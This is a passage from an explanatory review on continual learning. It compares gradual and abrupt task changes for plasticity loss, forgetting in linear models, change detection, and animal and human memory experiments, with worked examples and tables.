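Dohare and colleagues also show that gradual change can cause the problem. In their Slowly-Changing Regression test, each input is a string of 0s and 1s. Some bits are random for every example. The others stay fixed for a set number of examples, and then one of them flips. A fixed network with 100 hidden units supplies the right answers, so the learner gets different inputs over time, but the right answer to each input stays the same.

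The learner has just five hidden units. Over 3 million examples, its error started low and then rose for all six types of hidden unit and every learning rate tested. With two common types, ReLU and tanh, the error rose to that of a linear network.

This result may differ from Liu and Mou's because the learner is too small to match the right answers everywhere. It has to keep adjusting its approximation to whichever inputs are common at the time, and the next approximation may be worse than the last one and not close to it. Liu and Mou's theorem rules out both. Each bit flip is also a small but sudden change, so the test doesn't show what would happen if the flipped bit became common gradually.

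Agents can lose plasticity even when the environment doesn't change. Dohare and colleagues used PPO to train the simulated ant on a floor with constant friction. It improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse, and after 20 million steps it was failing in every episode. Most of the network's units had become inactive, as in the tests with changing tasks. Although the task stayed the same, the ant's data still changed as its behaviour changed.

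*Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) reports a similar loss of plasticity in a fixed prediction problem whose target values are large on average. It also treats the smoothness of a change as a separate factor that can affect plasticity. The evidence better supports treating abruptness as one of several causes than calling the whole problem an artifact of abrupt changes.

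*Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* proposes a mechanism that doesn't require a sudden change. Gradient descent can get trapped when units freeze or when two units become exact copies. Copies receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. A gradual sequence might keep a network out of such traps, and Liu and Mou's lower count of inactive units is consistent with that. But it is not obvious how slower change would free a network that is already trapped.

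Networks can also lose the ability to learn when the changes look small. Chung, Cherif and colleagues (2024), in *Parseval Regularization for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, object that shuffled pixels and switches between Atari games are more drastic than the changes a practical agent would face. In one of their tests, an agent walks around a 15-by-15 grid and only the goal moves, once every 40,000 steps. The reward depends on the agent's distance from the goal, so the agent needs little exploration. Yet agents often got stuck at a success rate of zero unless they used a penalty that keeps each layer's weight vectors at right angles to one another. The goal still moved abruptly, so the test leaves open whether a slower change would cause the same trouble.

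Language models may lose little of their ability to learn over short sequences of tasks. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning on one task after another, with the optimiser's state reset at each switch. Later tasks became only slightly harder to fit.

Liu and Mou's gradual learners always had an easy route to the next task, so their high accuracy doesn't show how well they would learn after a sudden change. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) measures plasticity by training a model for a long time and then checking how much it can improve on new data with a fixed amount of further training. A researcher could do the same with one network from the end of a gradual sequence, one from the end of an abrupt sequence and one with fresh random weights, switching all three to the same unfamiliar task. The gradual sequence would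 have preserved plasticity if its network learned as well as the fresh one, but would only have hidden the loss if its network did as badly as the one from the abrupt sequence.

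## Whether slow change protects or erodes old knowledge

Liu and Mou measured how well networks learn new tasks when change is slow, but this doesn't show how well they remember old ones. Slow change can protect or erode old knowledge, depending largely on whether the old task keeps appearing while the new one takes over. In a simple linear model, changing the task itself in small steps can cause far more forgetting than a single jump, while mixing old and new examples can prevent forgetting altogether. Experiments on real data are harder to interpret, partly because of how they measure forgetting.

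### A robot with two motors

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, studied a learner simple enough to analyse exactly. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. It trains on each task until the error is zero, starting from the weights it had after the previous task, and has no protection against forgetting. They assume that a single set of weights would solve every task. They have in mind something like a pedestrian detector that trains in one country after another, where the job stays the same but the streets look different.

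This example uses their setting but is not from their work. Suppose a robot must predict how hard its two motors push together, given the power sent to each. The left motor's true strength is $a$ and the right motor's is $b$. The robot's two weights are its estimates of these strengths, and both start at zero. In task 1, only the left motor runs, so the input is $(1, 0)$ and the correct answer is $a$. In task 2, the input is $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ and the correct answer is $a\cos\theta + b\sin\theta$. The angle $\theta$ sets how different the tasks are. At 0 degrees they are identical, and at 90 degrees task 2 uses only the right motor.

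After task 1, the weights are $(a, 0)$. The robot's first prediction on task 2 is therefore too low by $b\sin\theta$. Gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the inputs until this error disappears, which gives

$$(a + b\sin\theta\cos\theta,\; b\sin^2\theta)$$

The left motor's weight is now wrong by $b\sin\theta\cos\theta$, so the loss on task 1 has risen from zero to

$$b^2\sin^2\theta\cos^2\theta$$

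Forgetting is greatest when the tasks are 45 degrees apart, where it is $0.25b^2$. At 90 degrees it is zero, because running the right motor alone does not change the robot's estimate of the left one. Forgetting again peaks at intermediate similarity. Evron and colleagues prove the general version for two tasks, which is that the learner avoids forgetting for every possible set of right answers only if every angle between the tasks is 0 or 90 degrees.

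### Reaching the same task in small turns

Now suppose the power shifts from one motor to the other in $n$ equal turns, and the robot trains fully after each. After task 1, its weights are a distance $b$ from the true strengths. Training on a task removes the part of this gap that lies along the task's input and leaves the part at right angles to it. When the input then turns by $\theta/n$, training multiplies the length of the gap by $\cos(\theta/n)$. After $n$ turns the gap is $b\cos^n(\theta/n)$, and a fraction $\sin\theta$ of it lies along the input of task 1. The loss on task 1 is therefore

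$$b^2\sin^2\theta\cos^{2n}(\theta/n)$$

For a total change of 90 degrees, the results are as follows, in units of $b^2$:

| Turns | Squared error on meeting the first new task | Sum of squared errors on meeting all the new tasks | Final loss on task 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

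The robot that jumps makes a large error but forgets nothing. The one that takes a hundred turns is rarely wrong about its current task, but its final loss on task 1 is almost as large as possible.

With two turns, both motors get equal power halfway through and push harder than the robot expects. The robot can't tell which motor is responsible, so it raises both estimates by the same amount, to $(a + 0.5b,\; 0.5b)$. When the right motor then runs alone, the robot corrects that motor's estimate to $b$, but the left estimate stays at $a + 0.5b$. With ten turns, the first new task still sends most of the power to the left motor, so the robot attributes nearly all of the unexpected push to the left motor, although the right one caused it. By the end, its estimate for the left motor is $0.88b$ too high.

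Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?*, give the general rule behind the table. If $w_t$ is the set of weights after task $t$ and $w_\star$ is a solution to all the tasks, then

$$\lVert w_t - w_\star\rVert^2 = \lVert w_{t-1} - w_\star\rVert^2 - \lVert w_t - w_{t-1}\rVert^2$$

Each move of the weights reduces their squared distance to the shared solution by the square of the move's length. Ten moves a tenth as long therefore make only a tenth as much progress as one full move. In the robot example, the squared move equals the squared error when the robot meets the task, which is why the last two columns of the table add up to 1. The robot learns about the right motor only from its errors, so it learns less when slow change keeps those errors small.

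The size of the total change matters too. At 45 degrees, the loss on task 1 is $0.25b^2$ after one turn and $0.47b^2$ after ten smaller turns. At 10 degrees, it is about $0.03b^2$ either way, so a slow transition does little extra harm when the first and last tasks are similar.

Evron and colleagues use slowly turning tasks to prove that forgetting can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. They measure forgetting as the average loss over every task seen. If the tasks turn evenly through 90 degrees in very small steps, this average tends to only half of $b^2$, because the learner still does well on the most recent tasks. They therefore place most of the tasks close to the first one. To guarantee an average above 90% of the maximum, their construction uses 7,201 tasks, with 7,081 of them in the first 7.4 degrees. They compare the effect to one in quantum physics, where a series of closely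 spaced measurements can steer a system from one state to another.

### What the calculation leaves out

The result depends on the robot training fully on every intermediate task. If it made little progress on each, its weights would still be near $(a, 0)$ when it reached task 2, and training there would have much the same effect as the jump. A gradual transition is close to an abrupt one when the tasks change quickly compared with how fast the learner learns.

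Slow change also protects old knowledge only if the tasks share a solution. In the stride example they don't, so a robot that trains fully on ice ends with the same dry-floor loss whether the floor changed overnight or over a month.

The model is linear, its data have no noise, and the robot keeps no old examples. Evron and colleagues point out that such results also apply to very wide networks when those networks behave like linear models. Networks of ordinary size often change their internal features as they learn, and the calculation does not account for this.

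The two-motor calculation only partly matches Korte and colleagues' experiment with a moving teacher. In the calculation, finer steps raise the final loss on every earlier task. In the experiment, they raised the error on the parts of the path least like the final task but lowered it on the parts most like it. The teacher's outputs for the same input changed along the path, so the tasks conflicted in a way that the motor tasks don't, and the tasks were also shorter when the steps were finer.

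### Similar or dissimilar neighbours

If large moves bring the weights closer to a shared solution, a learner should remember more when each task differs a lot from the one before, and experiments on task order test this related prediction. Tsipory and colleagues divided the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 into 50 two-class tasks and trained only the last layer of a network already trained to recognise the images. At each step, they chose the remaining task that differed most from what the learner knew, measured either by the learner's error on the task or by how far the weights would have to move. Both rules gave higher average accuracy than a random order, and both also did better than a random order on artificial regression tasks.

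Li and Hiratani (2025), in *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks*, reached a similar conclusion using a different linear model and tests on three image datasets. In one calculation with seven moderately similar tasks, making the first two more alike raises the final error, while making the first and last more alike lowers it. They report that Bell and Lawrence had expected the smoothest path through a set of tasks to work best but found that the roughest path did. Tsipory and colleagues add that those earlier results were not always statistically significant. *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning* (2023) also finds that, for linear models, the order with the least forgetting tends to put dissimilar tasks next to each other early on.

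Cao and colleagues found the opposite in an experiment with two similar tasks and four dissimilar ones. Forgetting increased as they moved the second similar task further from the first, although a similar task late in the sequence might have been expected to act as a reminder. Their theory concerns a learner that sees each example once instead of training until the error is gone, which may explain some of the disagreement.

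Placing dissimilar tasks next to each other does not guarantee good memory, even in the linear setting. Tsipory and colleagues constructed sets of tasks for which always choosing the most different task next leads to severe forgetting, however many tasks there are, while a random order does not. Letting the learner return to earlier tasks removes this failure. They also mention studies in which placing similar tasks together worked better, but those studies trained a separate model for each task, so the benefit came from transfer rather than from less forgetting.

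All of these experiments switch abruptly and rearrange a fixed set of tasks. A slow transition instead inserts new tasks between two old ones, so the experiments on order support the reasoning behind the calculation but don't test transition width. Rearranging tasks also changes which ones come last, and Li and Hiratani found the best results when the most typical tasks were at the end.

The choice also depends on what the designer wants from the learner. Tsipory and colleagues suggest that making consecutive tasks similar may be better for accurate predictions during training, while making them dissimilar may be better for low average error across all the tasks afterwards. *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks* (2024) describes a benefit during training. In networks with a separate output layer for each task, inserting intermediate datasets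 between dissimilar tasks can reduce how much old learning hinders new learning.

### What changes when the old task keeps coming back

In the same two-motor example, changing tasks gradually by mixing them has the opposite effect from slow turning. Suppose some batches contain examples of both tasks. Only the weights $(a, b)$ fit both, so training on one such batch until the error is gone teaches the robot the true strength of both motors. When task 1 later disappears from the stream, the robot makes no errors on task 2, so its weights don't change and it forgets nothing. This works at any angle above zero. Replay would do the same with a single stored example from task 1.

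If the stream alternates between whole batches of each task, the protection builds up more slowly. After $k$ batches in total, ending with task 2, the loss on task 1 is

$$b^2\sin^2\theta\,(\cos^2\theta)^{k-1}$$

At 45 degrees, forgetting is $0.25b^2$ after two batches, $0.06b^2$ after four and $0.02b^2$ after six. Evron and colleagues show that the angle that causes the most forgetting shrinks as the tasks repeat, from 45 degrees after one visit to each task to about 13 degrees after ten. Similar tasks cause little forgetting at first, but it takes longer to disappear.

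Slow turning also does less harm if it reverses. If the power swings from the left motor to the right and back in ten turns each way, every swing multiplies the loss at the far end by 0.78. After ten swings, that loss has fallen to $0.08b^2$. Evron and colleagues prove that whenever a learner of this kind goes back and forth through a fixed set of tasks, its forgetting shrinks towards zero. Friction that follows a sine wave could therefore give a very different result from friction that drifts in one direction at the same speed.

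### Mixing on real data

Sun and colleagues tested the effect of transition width directly and measured forgetting. They used their Gaussian schedule to vary how much neighbouring tasks overlap in CoraFull, a set of scientific papers linked by citations. In the table, online accuracy is the average over the whole stream. Forgetting is in percentage points, and a higher number is worse, although Sun and colleagues print it with a minus sign. The column headings give the overlap index, which is the share of the stream in which no single task dominates.

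| Method | Online accuracy, 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.92 | Forgetting, 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 10.6 | 16.2 | 21.9 | 57.1 | 65.4 | 60.5 |
| Replay | 23.8 | 30.0 | 27.8 | 37.6 | 41.6 | 48.0 |
| A-GEM | 21.1 | 23.5 | 29.9 | 38.4 | 53.1 | 53.9 |
| DMSG | 30.3 | 32.1 | 34.1 | 29.6 | 33.2 | 37.6 |
| MAS* | 14.0 | 16.2 | 29.8 | 55.0 | 63.8 | 44.8 |

A-GEM is a more efficient version of Gradient Episodic Memory. DMSG stores a varied set of examples and generates new ones from them. MAS* is a consolidation method designed to detect changes in the data automatically.

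Every method had higher online accuracy at the highest overlap setting than at the lowest, though replay's accuracy peaked in between. Sun and colleagues attribute the gain to implicit rehearsal. They also conclude that overlap makes old knowledge harder to preserve, because it weakens the training signal for each task. Replay, A-GEM and DMSG forgot more at each higher level of overlap, but the unprotected network's forgetting rose and then partly fell, and MAS* forgot less at the highest level than at the lowest. Each figure is an average of only three runs.

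The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the linear model, in which mixing prevents forgetting. The linear robot trains on each batch until it makes no errors, whereas Sun and colleagues' networks process each batch of ten items once. With only one pass, an old task that supplies one item in ten may have too little influence to preserve what the network knew. Sun and colleagues don't test their explanation separately, for example by keeping the overlap fixed and training for longer on each batch.

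### A larger fall from a higher peak

Sun and colleagues' measure of forgetting makes it hard to tell whether overlap eroded old knowledge. They subtract each task's final accuracy from its best accuracy, so a task that peaks at 70% and ends at 32% has a forgetting score of 38. A task that peaks at 90% and ends at 42% scores 48, even though its final accuracy is higher.

They don't report final accuracy for the different levels of overlap, and the figures they do give aren't enough to show how it changed. Since accuracy can't peak above 100%, replay's final accuracy was at most 62.4% with the lowest overlap and 52.0% with the highest, but within those limits it could have risen, fallen or stayed the same as overlap increased.

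On RomanEmpire, a graph of the words in a Wikipedia article, raising the overlap index from 0.11 to 0.88 reduced forgetting from 36.3 to 8.0 points for the unprotected network and from 23.1 to 6.4 for replay. Every other method also forgot less. Sun and colleagues suggest that the graph's structure, in which neighbouring words usually have different labels, amplifies the effect of overlap.

Lower peaks could explain part of the fall, but not all of it. When a network trains on one task at a time, it can score well on that task by naming only the classes it has just seen. With heavy overlap it has to tell more classes apart, so it may never score as high and has less accuracy to lose. But the unprotected network averaged 49.1% over the stream at the highest overlap, so its peaks must have averaged at least that much, and its final accuracy was at least 41.1%. It therefore kept much of what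 it had learned, with no protection except what the stream provided.

Sun and colleagues do report final accuracy for a brief blur, in which they mix neighbouring tasks for ten batches around each switch. These are the results for the unprotected network, in per cent:

| Dataset | Final accuracy, hard switch | Final accuracy, ten-batch blur |
|---|---|---|
| Arxiv (scientific papers) | 12.2 | 24.8 |
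| CoraFull | 14.1 | 19.9 |
| Reddit (forum posts) | 28.3 | 23.8 |
| RomanEmpire | 49.4 | 31.4 |

The blur helped on two datasets and hurt on the other two, but it probably did not cause all of these differences. Each Arxiv task has so many papers that ten batches are only a small part of it, yet final accuracy doubled. On RomanEmpire, scattering 10% of every task over the whole stream should have given the network some rehearsal, but its final accuracy was only 18.2%. With three runs per setting, differences between the streams may matter as much as the transitions.

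In the image experiment by Patil and colleagues, the learner retained no more old knowledge when the old task was phased out gradually than when it stopped suddenly after the same amount of rehearsal. This is clearer evidence that rehearsal, rather than gradual change, preserves old knowledge.

### Whether methods degrade under smooth change

Sun and colleagues also say that continual learning methods get substantially worse when transitions are smooth, which seems to contradict the rise in online accuracy. Much of the contradiction comes from comparing different scores. They report accuracy at the end of the stream for hard switches, but average accuracy over the whole stream for smooth ones, including on tasks that haven't started yet. A network that learned every task perfectly and forgot nothing would average only about 50% on the second score, because halfway through the stream it hasn't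 been trained on half of the tasks.

This also exaggerates the gap between the methods and a network trained on all the data at once. On CoraFull, the best method scored 34.1% and the network trained on all the data scored 86.3%. A learner that reached 86.3% on each task as it arrived, and kept that accuracy, would still average only about 43% over the stream.

A narrower version of the claim holds when the scoring measure stays the same. On CoraFull, the best method's lead over the unprotected network shrank from 19.7 points at the lowest overlap to 15.9 and then 12.2 at the highest. On RomanEmpire, replay led by 7.5 points at the lowest overlap and was half a point behind at the highest. The methods became less useful mainly because the unprotected network improved, as it would if the stream already supplied some of the rehearsal the methods are meant to provide.

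## Whether the learner notices that something has changed

EWC and several other methods protect old knowledge only when triggered, normally at a marked task switch. If the switch isn't marked, the program has to detect it. Most detection methods rely on a large surprise, which a slow change may never produce. Some theories of animal and human memory similarly predict that a large surprise starts a new memory, while small surprises edit the old one. Experiments partly support these theories.

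### Finding task boundaries from the loss

A "task-free" method works without marked task boundaries. Aljundi, Kelchtermans and Tuytelaars published an early one in 2019. It tracks the average and variability of the loss over recent batches. When both are low, the network has probably learned the current material, so the method recalculates how much each weight matters. It doesn't do this again until the loss has clearly risen, which suggests new material, and then become low and stable again.

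In the overnight floor test, the robot's loss jumps from 0 to 9 on its first step onto ice. In the month-long test, suppose the best stride shortens by 0.1 decimetres a day. A robot that has fully adapted to yesterday's floor then starts each day with a loss of only 0.01. A loss threshold between 0.01 and 9 would detect the overnight change but miss the gradual one, although both robots end up with the same stride.

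Korte and colleagues point out that even with automatic detection, the experimenter still has to choose the criterion for a boundary, and different criteria give different boundaries in the same stream.

Some newer methods, such as Chua and colleagues' chains of weight copies, don't try to detect task changes. A good memory score doesn't prove that a detector worked, since the rehearsal in a mixed stream can protect old knowledge by itself.

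### A change detector on a jump and on a ramp

Researchers in streaming machine learning, who usually care more about fast adaptation than about memory, have built many statistical change detectors. Cossu and colleagues describe three families. One tracks the learner's errors, another compares recent data with older data, and a third combines several statistical tests. When ice looks exactly like dry floor, a detector that compares only the robot's camera images can't find the change, but one that tracks the learner's errors can.

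The cumulative sum is a simple detector that works on any stream of numbers:

$$S \leftarrow \max(0,\; S + x - 0.5)$$

Here $x$ is how far the latest observation lies above its usual level, or baseline. The 0.5 allows for ordinary variation, and the detector raises an alarm when $S$ passes 5. Without noise, a jump of 2 adds 1.5 to $S$ at every step, so $S$ goes to 1.5, 3, 4.5 and 6, and the alarm comes at the fourth step.

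Now suppose the level rises by 0.01 per step. For the first 50 steps, $x$ doesn't exceed the allowance, so $S$ stays at zero. After that, $S$ grows by 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on, and passes 5 at step 82, when the level has risen by 0.82.

That calculation assumes a baseline fixed at the starting level. Many detectors instead use a recent average, so that they can keep working after the world has changed. An average of the last 40 observations trails the ramp by about 0.2, which is below the allowance, so $S$ never leaves zero:

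| Baseline | Alarm after a jump of 2 | Alarm on a ramp of 0.01 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at the starting level | Step 4 | Step 82 |
| Average of the last 200 observations | Step 4 | Step 98 |
| Average of the last 40 observations | Step 4 | Never |

With the shortest baseline, the ramp could continue for 10,000 steps and raise the level to 100 without triggering an alarm, because detection depends on how much the level changes within the stretch of data the detector keeps.

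With a lower allowance, the detector would catch the ramp but would also give more false alarms, because real observations are noisy. If they vary with a standard deviation of 1, a detector with a fixed baseline gives a false alarm about once every 900 steps on average with an allowance of 0.5, and about once every 60 steps with an allowance of 0.1.

A learner that keeps adapting can hide drift from a detector, as a moving baseline does. If the detector tracks the learner's errors and the learner follows the drift closely, the errors stay small and the detector has little to pick up. Such a detector would have missed the hundred small turns in the two-motor example.

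Mixing is easier to detect than interpolation. Each observation from the new task has the full jump of 2 and raises $S$ by 1.5, while each one from the old task lowers it by 0.5. On average, $S$ rises once more than a quarter of the observations come from the new task, but four new-task observations in a row by chance set off the alarm sooner.

### Inferring a hidden cause

A detector only signals that something has changed. A learner can also try to infer which of several hidden situations, or "modes", it is in, and keep a separate memory for each. If an old mode returns, the learner can then reuse that mode's memory.

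Gershman, Radulescu and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Computations Underlying the Dynamics of Memory Updating*, describe a model of this kind. Before each observation, the model gives every mode a starting probability:

$$P(\text{old mode } k) \propto N_k + \beta_k, \qquad P(\text{new mode}) \propto \alpha$$

$N_k$ counts the earlier observations that the model assigned to mode $k$. The bonus $\beta_k$ applies only to the mode in use at the previous step, because situations tend to persist. A larger $\alpha$ makes new modes more likely. The model multiplies each mode's probability by how well that mode predicts the observation, and chooses the mode with the highest result. It then moves that mode's estimate part of the way towards the observation.

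A calculation with invented numbers shows how surprise enters. Suppose the learner has assigned 20 observations to one mode, $\alpha$ is 1 and there is no bonus, so the old mode starts as the favourite by 20 to 1. Its predictions have a typical error of 1. A new mode could start almost anywhere, with a standard deviation of about 32, so it gives a low probability to any particular value. If the observation differs from the old mode's prediction by $d$, the odds in favour of the old mode are about

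$$632\, e^{-d^2/2}$$

At a surprise of 1, the odds favor the old mode by about 380 to 1. At 3 they still favor it by 7 to 1, but at 5 they favor a new mode by more than 400 to 1. The odds are even at about 3.6. A single step of 5 therefore starts a new memory, while five steps of 1 edit the old one, as long as the old memory's estimate keeps up with the steps.

To test the idea, Gershman and colleagues showed 32 students sequences of 18 lines that varied in length and angle. The students predicted each line before seeing it, and at the end of a sequence they redrew one of the first three from memory. In half the sequences, each line differed from the previous one by 0.89 millimetres and 14.4 degrees. The other half included one step four times as large, between the ninth and tenth lines. The first and last lines were about equally far apart in both kinds of sequence, so total distance could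 not explain a difference in the redrawn lines.

After gradual sequences, students redrew the early line further from its true position and closer to the last line than they did after sequences with a sudden step. The sudden step had protected the earlier memory, as the model predicts. Of four versions of the model, only the full one, with several modes that each drift over time, reproduced this pattern. But it predicted the students' next-line guesses no better than a version with a single drifting mode, so the evidence for separate modes comes from the redrawing. Because the sequences never returned to an earlier situation, a simpler learner that starts a new memory after every big change and never reuses an old one could also explain the results.

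Gershman and colleagues relate their result to an earlier study of arm movements by Kagerer and colleagues. People reached for a target while the experimenters rotated what they saw, either suddenly or gradually. When the rotation ended, people in the gradual group made larger errors in the opposite direction than people in the sudden group, as if the training had altered their original skill.

### Gradual extinction of fear in rats

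A rat that has learned to fear a tone stops freezing if the tone is repeatedly played without a shock, a procedure called extinction. The fear often returns later, which suggests that extinction adds a second memory and leaves the first intact. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* (Gershman, Jones and colleagues, 2013) tested whether gradual extinction would change the original fear memory.

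Each rat first heard three tones that ended with a shock. The next day it heard 24 more. The standard group got no more shocks. The gradual group got five, spaced further and further apart, and the reverse group got five that came closer and closer together. The last nine tones were free of shocks for every rat. In one experiment the rats heard the tone again a month later. In another, different rats got two shocks without a tone the next day and heard the tone a day after that. The table gives the share of the tone that the rats spent frozen, in per cent:

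| Group | Tones with a shock | End of extinction | A month later | End of extinction, second experiment | After two reminder shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 24 | 28 | 13 | 54 |
| Gradual | 1, 3, 6, 10, 15 | 30 | 22 | 26 | 32 |
| Reverse | 1, 6, 10, 13, 15 | 27 | 34 | 23 | 56 |

The reverse group is a good control because it had the same number of shocks, with the first and last on the same tones, and only the spacing of the shocks differed. Fear came back in this group.

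The first experiment's results are more complicated than the table shows. In 2021, Gershman, Jones and colleagues published a *Corrigendum* that removed one rat included by mistake. The main result held, but the corrected analysis showed that freezing had risen significantly by the day after extinction in both groups that got extra shocks, and not in the standard group. The gradual group's fear therefore came back overnight and was lower again a month later, which an edited memory doesn't obviously explain.

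This was also gradual change by mixing, so a rat that expected a shock and got none was still fully surprised, however the experimenter spaced the shocks. Kennedy, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain*, used interpolation instead. Their rats learned to fear a tone paired with a 0.8-milliamp shock. The gradual group then got shocks of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 milliamps on successive days before the shocks stopped, while the standard group got no shocks after the initial training.

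Across six experiments, the 46 gradual rats froze less than the 47 standard rats when tested two or three weeks later, by about 0.9 standard deviations. Each experiment had only about eight rats per group, and results varied between experiments. In two of them, the gradual group did significantly better only after a reminder shock, and in another only after the delay. Kennedy and colleagues also gave some rats the same weak shocks in a scrambled order and moved others straight to the weakest shock. Neither group showed the benefit of the gradual treatment, so a few weak shocks alone are not enough.

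Gradual extinction led to more fear than standard extinction when the rats had learned the fear in a different box from the one used for extinction, or when three weeks passed between learning and extinction. Cochran and Cisler's hidden-cause model, which Kennedy and colleagues were testing, had predicted that gradual extinction would keep its advantage in both cases. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that a new place or a long delay adds to the surprise, so that even a small reduction in shock starts a new memory.

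Other results fit the theory less well. Kehoe and White gradually weakened the unpleasant stimulus in an experiment on rabbits, but the animals' eyelid responses still recovered between sessions. Gershman and colleagues suggest that equal steps in intensity may not feel equal, so one step could have acted as a jump. Popik and colleagues reduced the return of fear in rats even though they moved straight from 0.5 to 0.1 milliamps, which Kennedy and colleagues attribute to the smaller drop. These explanations are plausible, but without an independent measure of surprise, the theory can explain either result afterwards.

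Abrupt extinction can also have lasting effects. *The computational nature of memory modification* describes experiments in which a single reminder of the tone, 10 to 60 minutes before ordinary extinction, kept fear from returning in rats and people. Several groups have replicated the effect, but researchers dispute how general it is.

### Similar tasks and separate blocks

If small surprises change old memories, people should confuse similar tasks more than very different ones. Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, taught people where six plants grow on a ring in summer and in winter. The angle between the summer and winter positions was the same for all six plants. People then learned six new plants, for which the angle was either the same, shifted by 30 degrees or shifted by 180 degrees, and returned to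 the first six.

People applied the new angle to the old plants more often after the 30-degree shift than after the 180-degree shift, in both an initial sample and a replication. They also learned the new plants more easily after the smaller shift. After the 30-degree shift, about 48% of people mostly applied the new angle to the old plants, and the rest went back to the old angle. Those who went back remembered each plant's summer position better, so they may have relied more on memorising individual plants than on the rule.

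Simple linear networks, which had no change detector, showed the same pattern. They reused the same internal features after the small shift and overwrote the old angle, but plain gradient descent built a separate set of features after the large shift. A learner can therefore keep very different tasks apart without detecting a change.

Similarity can also hurt while people are still learning both tasks. Menghi, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of task similarity during representation learning*, asked people to predict whether a seed would grow, using light and water for one seed and its position on a screen for the other. The two tasks alternated unpredictably within a session. The 27 people whose tasks followed the same hidden rule got 60% right during training, compared with 67% for the 27 whose tasks followed different rules. The gap was smaller and no longer significant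 in a later test. In a follow-up, *Impact of Task Similarity and Training Regimes on Cognitive Transfer and Interference* (2025), similar rules helped when people learned the tasks in separate blocks, but only if the light-and-water task came first.

Training in blocks can help people even though it makes ordinary networks forget. In a 2018 experiment by Flesch and colleagues, people learned which pictures of trees to accept in two gardens. Leafiness mattered in one garden and the number of branches in the other. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* (2023) reports that people who trained on one garden at a time did better in a later mixed test than people who trained on both gardens mixed together.

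One explanation is that a long block gives people time to work out which hidden situation they are in. *A neural mechanism for online discovery of latent contexts* (2026) describes NeuraGEM, a network with a fast-changing variable that tracks the current situation. Like people, it learned to predict short stories when the same situation lasted for many stories, and learned poorly when the situation changed with every story. The 2023 work on trees instead proposes that the signal for the current garden fades slowly, so when the gardens are mixed, traces of the previous one blur the two tasks together. This explanation doesn't require the learner to infer hidden causes.

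Training in blocks doesn't always work better than mixing tasks. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* links the advantage of blocks to tasks with a simple rule that a few examples reveal, and predicts that mixing will work better for other tasks. A review of curriculum effects in multitask learning notes that in motor learning, blocks speed up practice but reduce retention. None of these experiments varies how gradually one task replaces another, since blocks and mixtures both switch abruptly and differ in how often they switch.

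### What a test with both kinds of change can diagnose

A designer can run one learner through an abrupt and a gradual version of the same change, record when it signals a change or starts a new memory, and test it on the old task throughout. If the learner keeps the old skill after the abrupt change but loses it after the gradual one, it may have failed to detect the gradual change, or it may have detected the change but protected the skill too weakly. To find out which, the designer can repeat the gradual run and trigger the protection by hand just before the change begins. If the learner now keeps the skill, the problem was missed detection.

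An alarm can also come too late to help. Suppose a robot with EWC detects the month-long change halfway through, when its stride has already shortened from 5 to 3.5. EWC would then anchor the stride at 3.5, which suits neither the dry floor nor the ice. The designer should therefore record both when the alarm came and what the learner had stored by then.

Testing several transition widths shows where detection fails. With the 40-observation baseline and no noise, a total change of 2 raises an alarm if it takes 60 steps but not if it takes 70. The designer also needs a run in which nothing changes, because otherwise a detector that raises constant alarms would appear to catch every drift.

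If the learner keeps the old skill after both the abrupt and the gradual change, it may not need to detect the change, or it may have kept practising the skill on old-task examples in the stream. Building the gradual version by interpolating between the tasks, rather than mixing their examples, helps distinguish these explanations.

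## When keeping old knowledge helps and when it slows adaptation

Protecting old skills is useful only if those skills will matter again, and otherwise it can slow the learner down. Lanzillotta and colleagues study this trade-off by comparing a learner that keeps training on everything it has seen with one that starts over at every task change. Chua and colleagues compare methods that protect old learning with methods that refresh parts of the network, in environments that drift slowly. Both groups score learners on the conditions they currently face, so old knowledge improves the score only if it helps under those conditions.

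### Remembering everything or starting afresh

Lanzillotta and colleagues' *joint learner* trains on a mixture of all the tasks so far, weighted by their durations, and keeps its weights when the task changes. Their *resetting learner* trains only on the current task and restarts from random weights at each change. Both learners are told when the task changes and make the same number of updates.

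*Transfer efficiency* is the resetting learner's average error during a task minus the joint learner's, so a positive value means that remembering helped. It has two parts. *Instability*, $I$, is how much higher the joint learner's error on the current task would be if both learners trained until they stopped improving. Despite its name, it doesn't measure forgetting. *Transient error*, $\delta$, is how far a learner's average error during the task lies above the level where it would eventually settle. Together they give

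$$\text{transfer efficiency} = -I + (\delta_{reset} - \delta_{joint})$$

For example, suppose a robot has learned to walk on a dry floor, where the best stride is 5, and moves to a damp one, where the best stride is 4. The joint robot trains equally on both floors, so its stride settles at 4.5 and its loss on the damp floor at 0.25. The resetting robot starts again from a stride of zero and eventually reaches 4, with no loss. At a learning rate of 0.1, each step closes a fifth of the gap between a robot's stride and the stride it is heading for. The average losses on the damp floor are:

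| Steps on the damp floor | Resetting robot | Joint robot | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.39 | 0.54 | 3.85 |
| 50 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| 165 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 500 | 0.09 | 0.26 | −0.17 |

### The critical task duration

The resetting robot's loss starts at 16 and shrinks by 36% per step, so over a long task it adds up to $16/0.36$, or about 44.4. The joint robot's loss above its final level adds up to about 3.2. Remembering therefore lowers the total loss by about 41.25 but adds 0.25 at every step, so the two robots' total losses are equal after $41.25/0.25 = 165$ steps.

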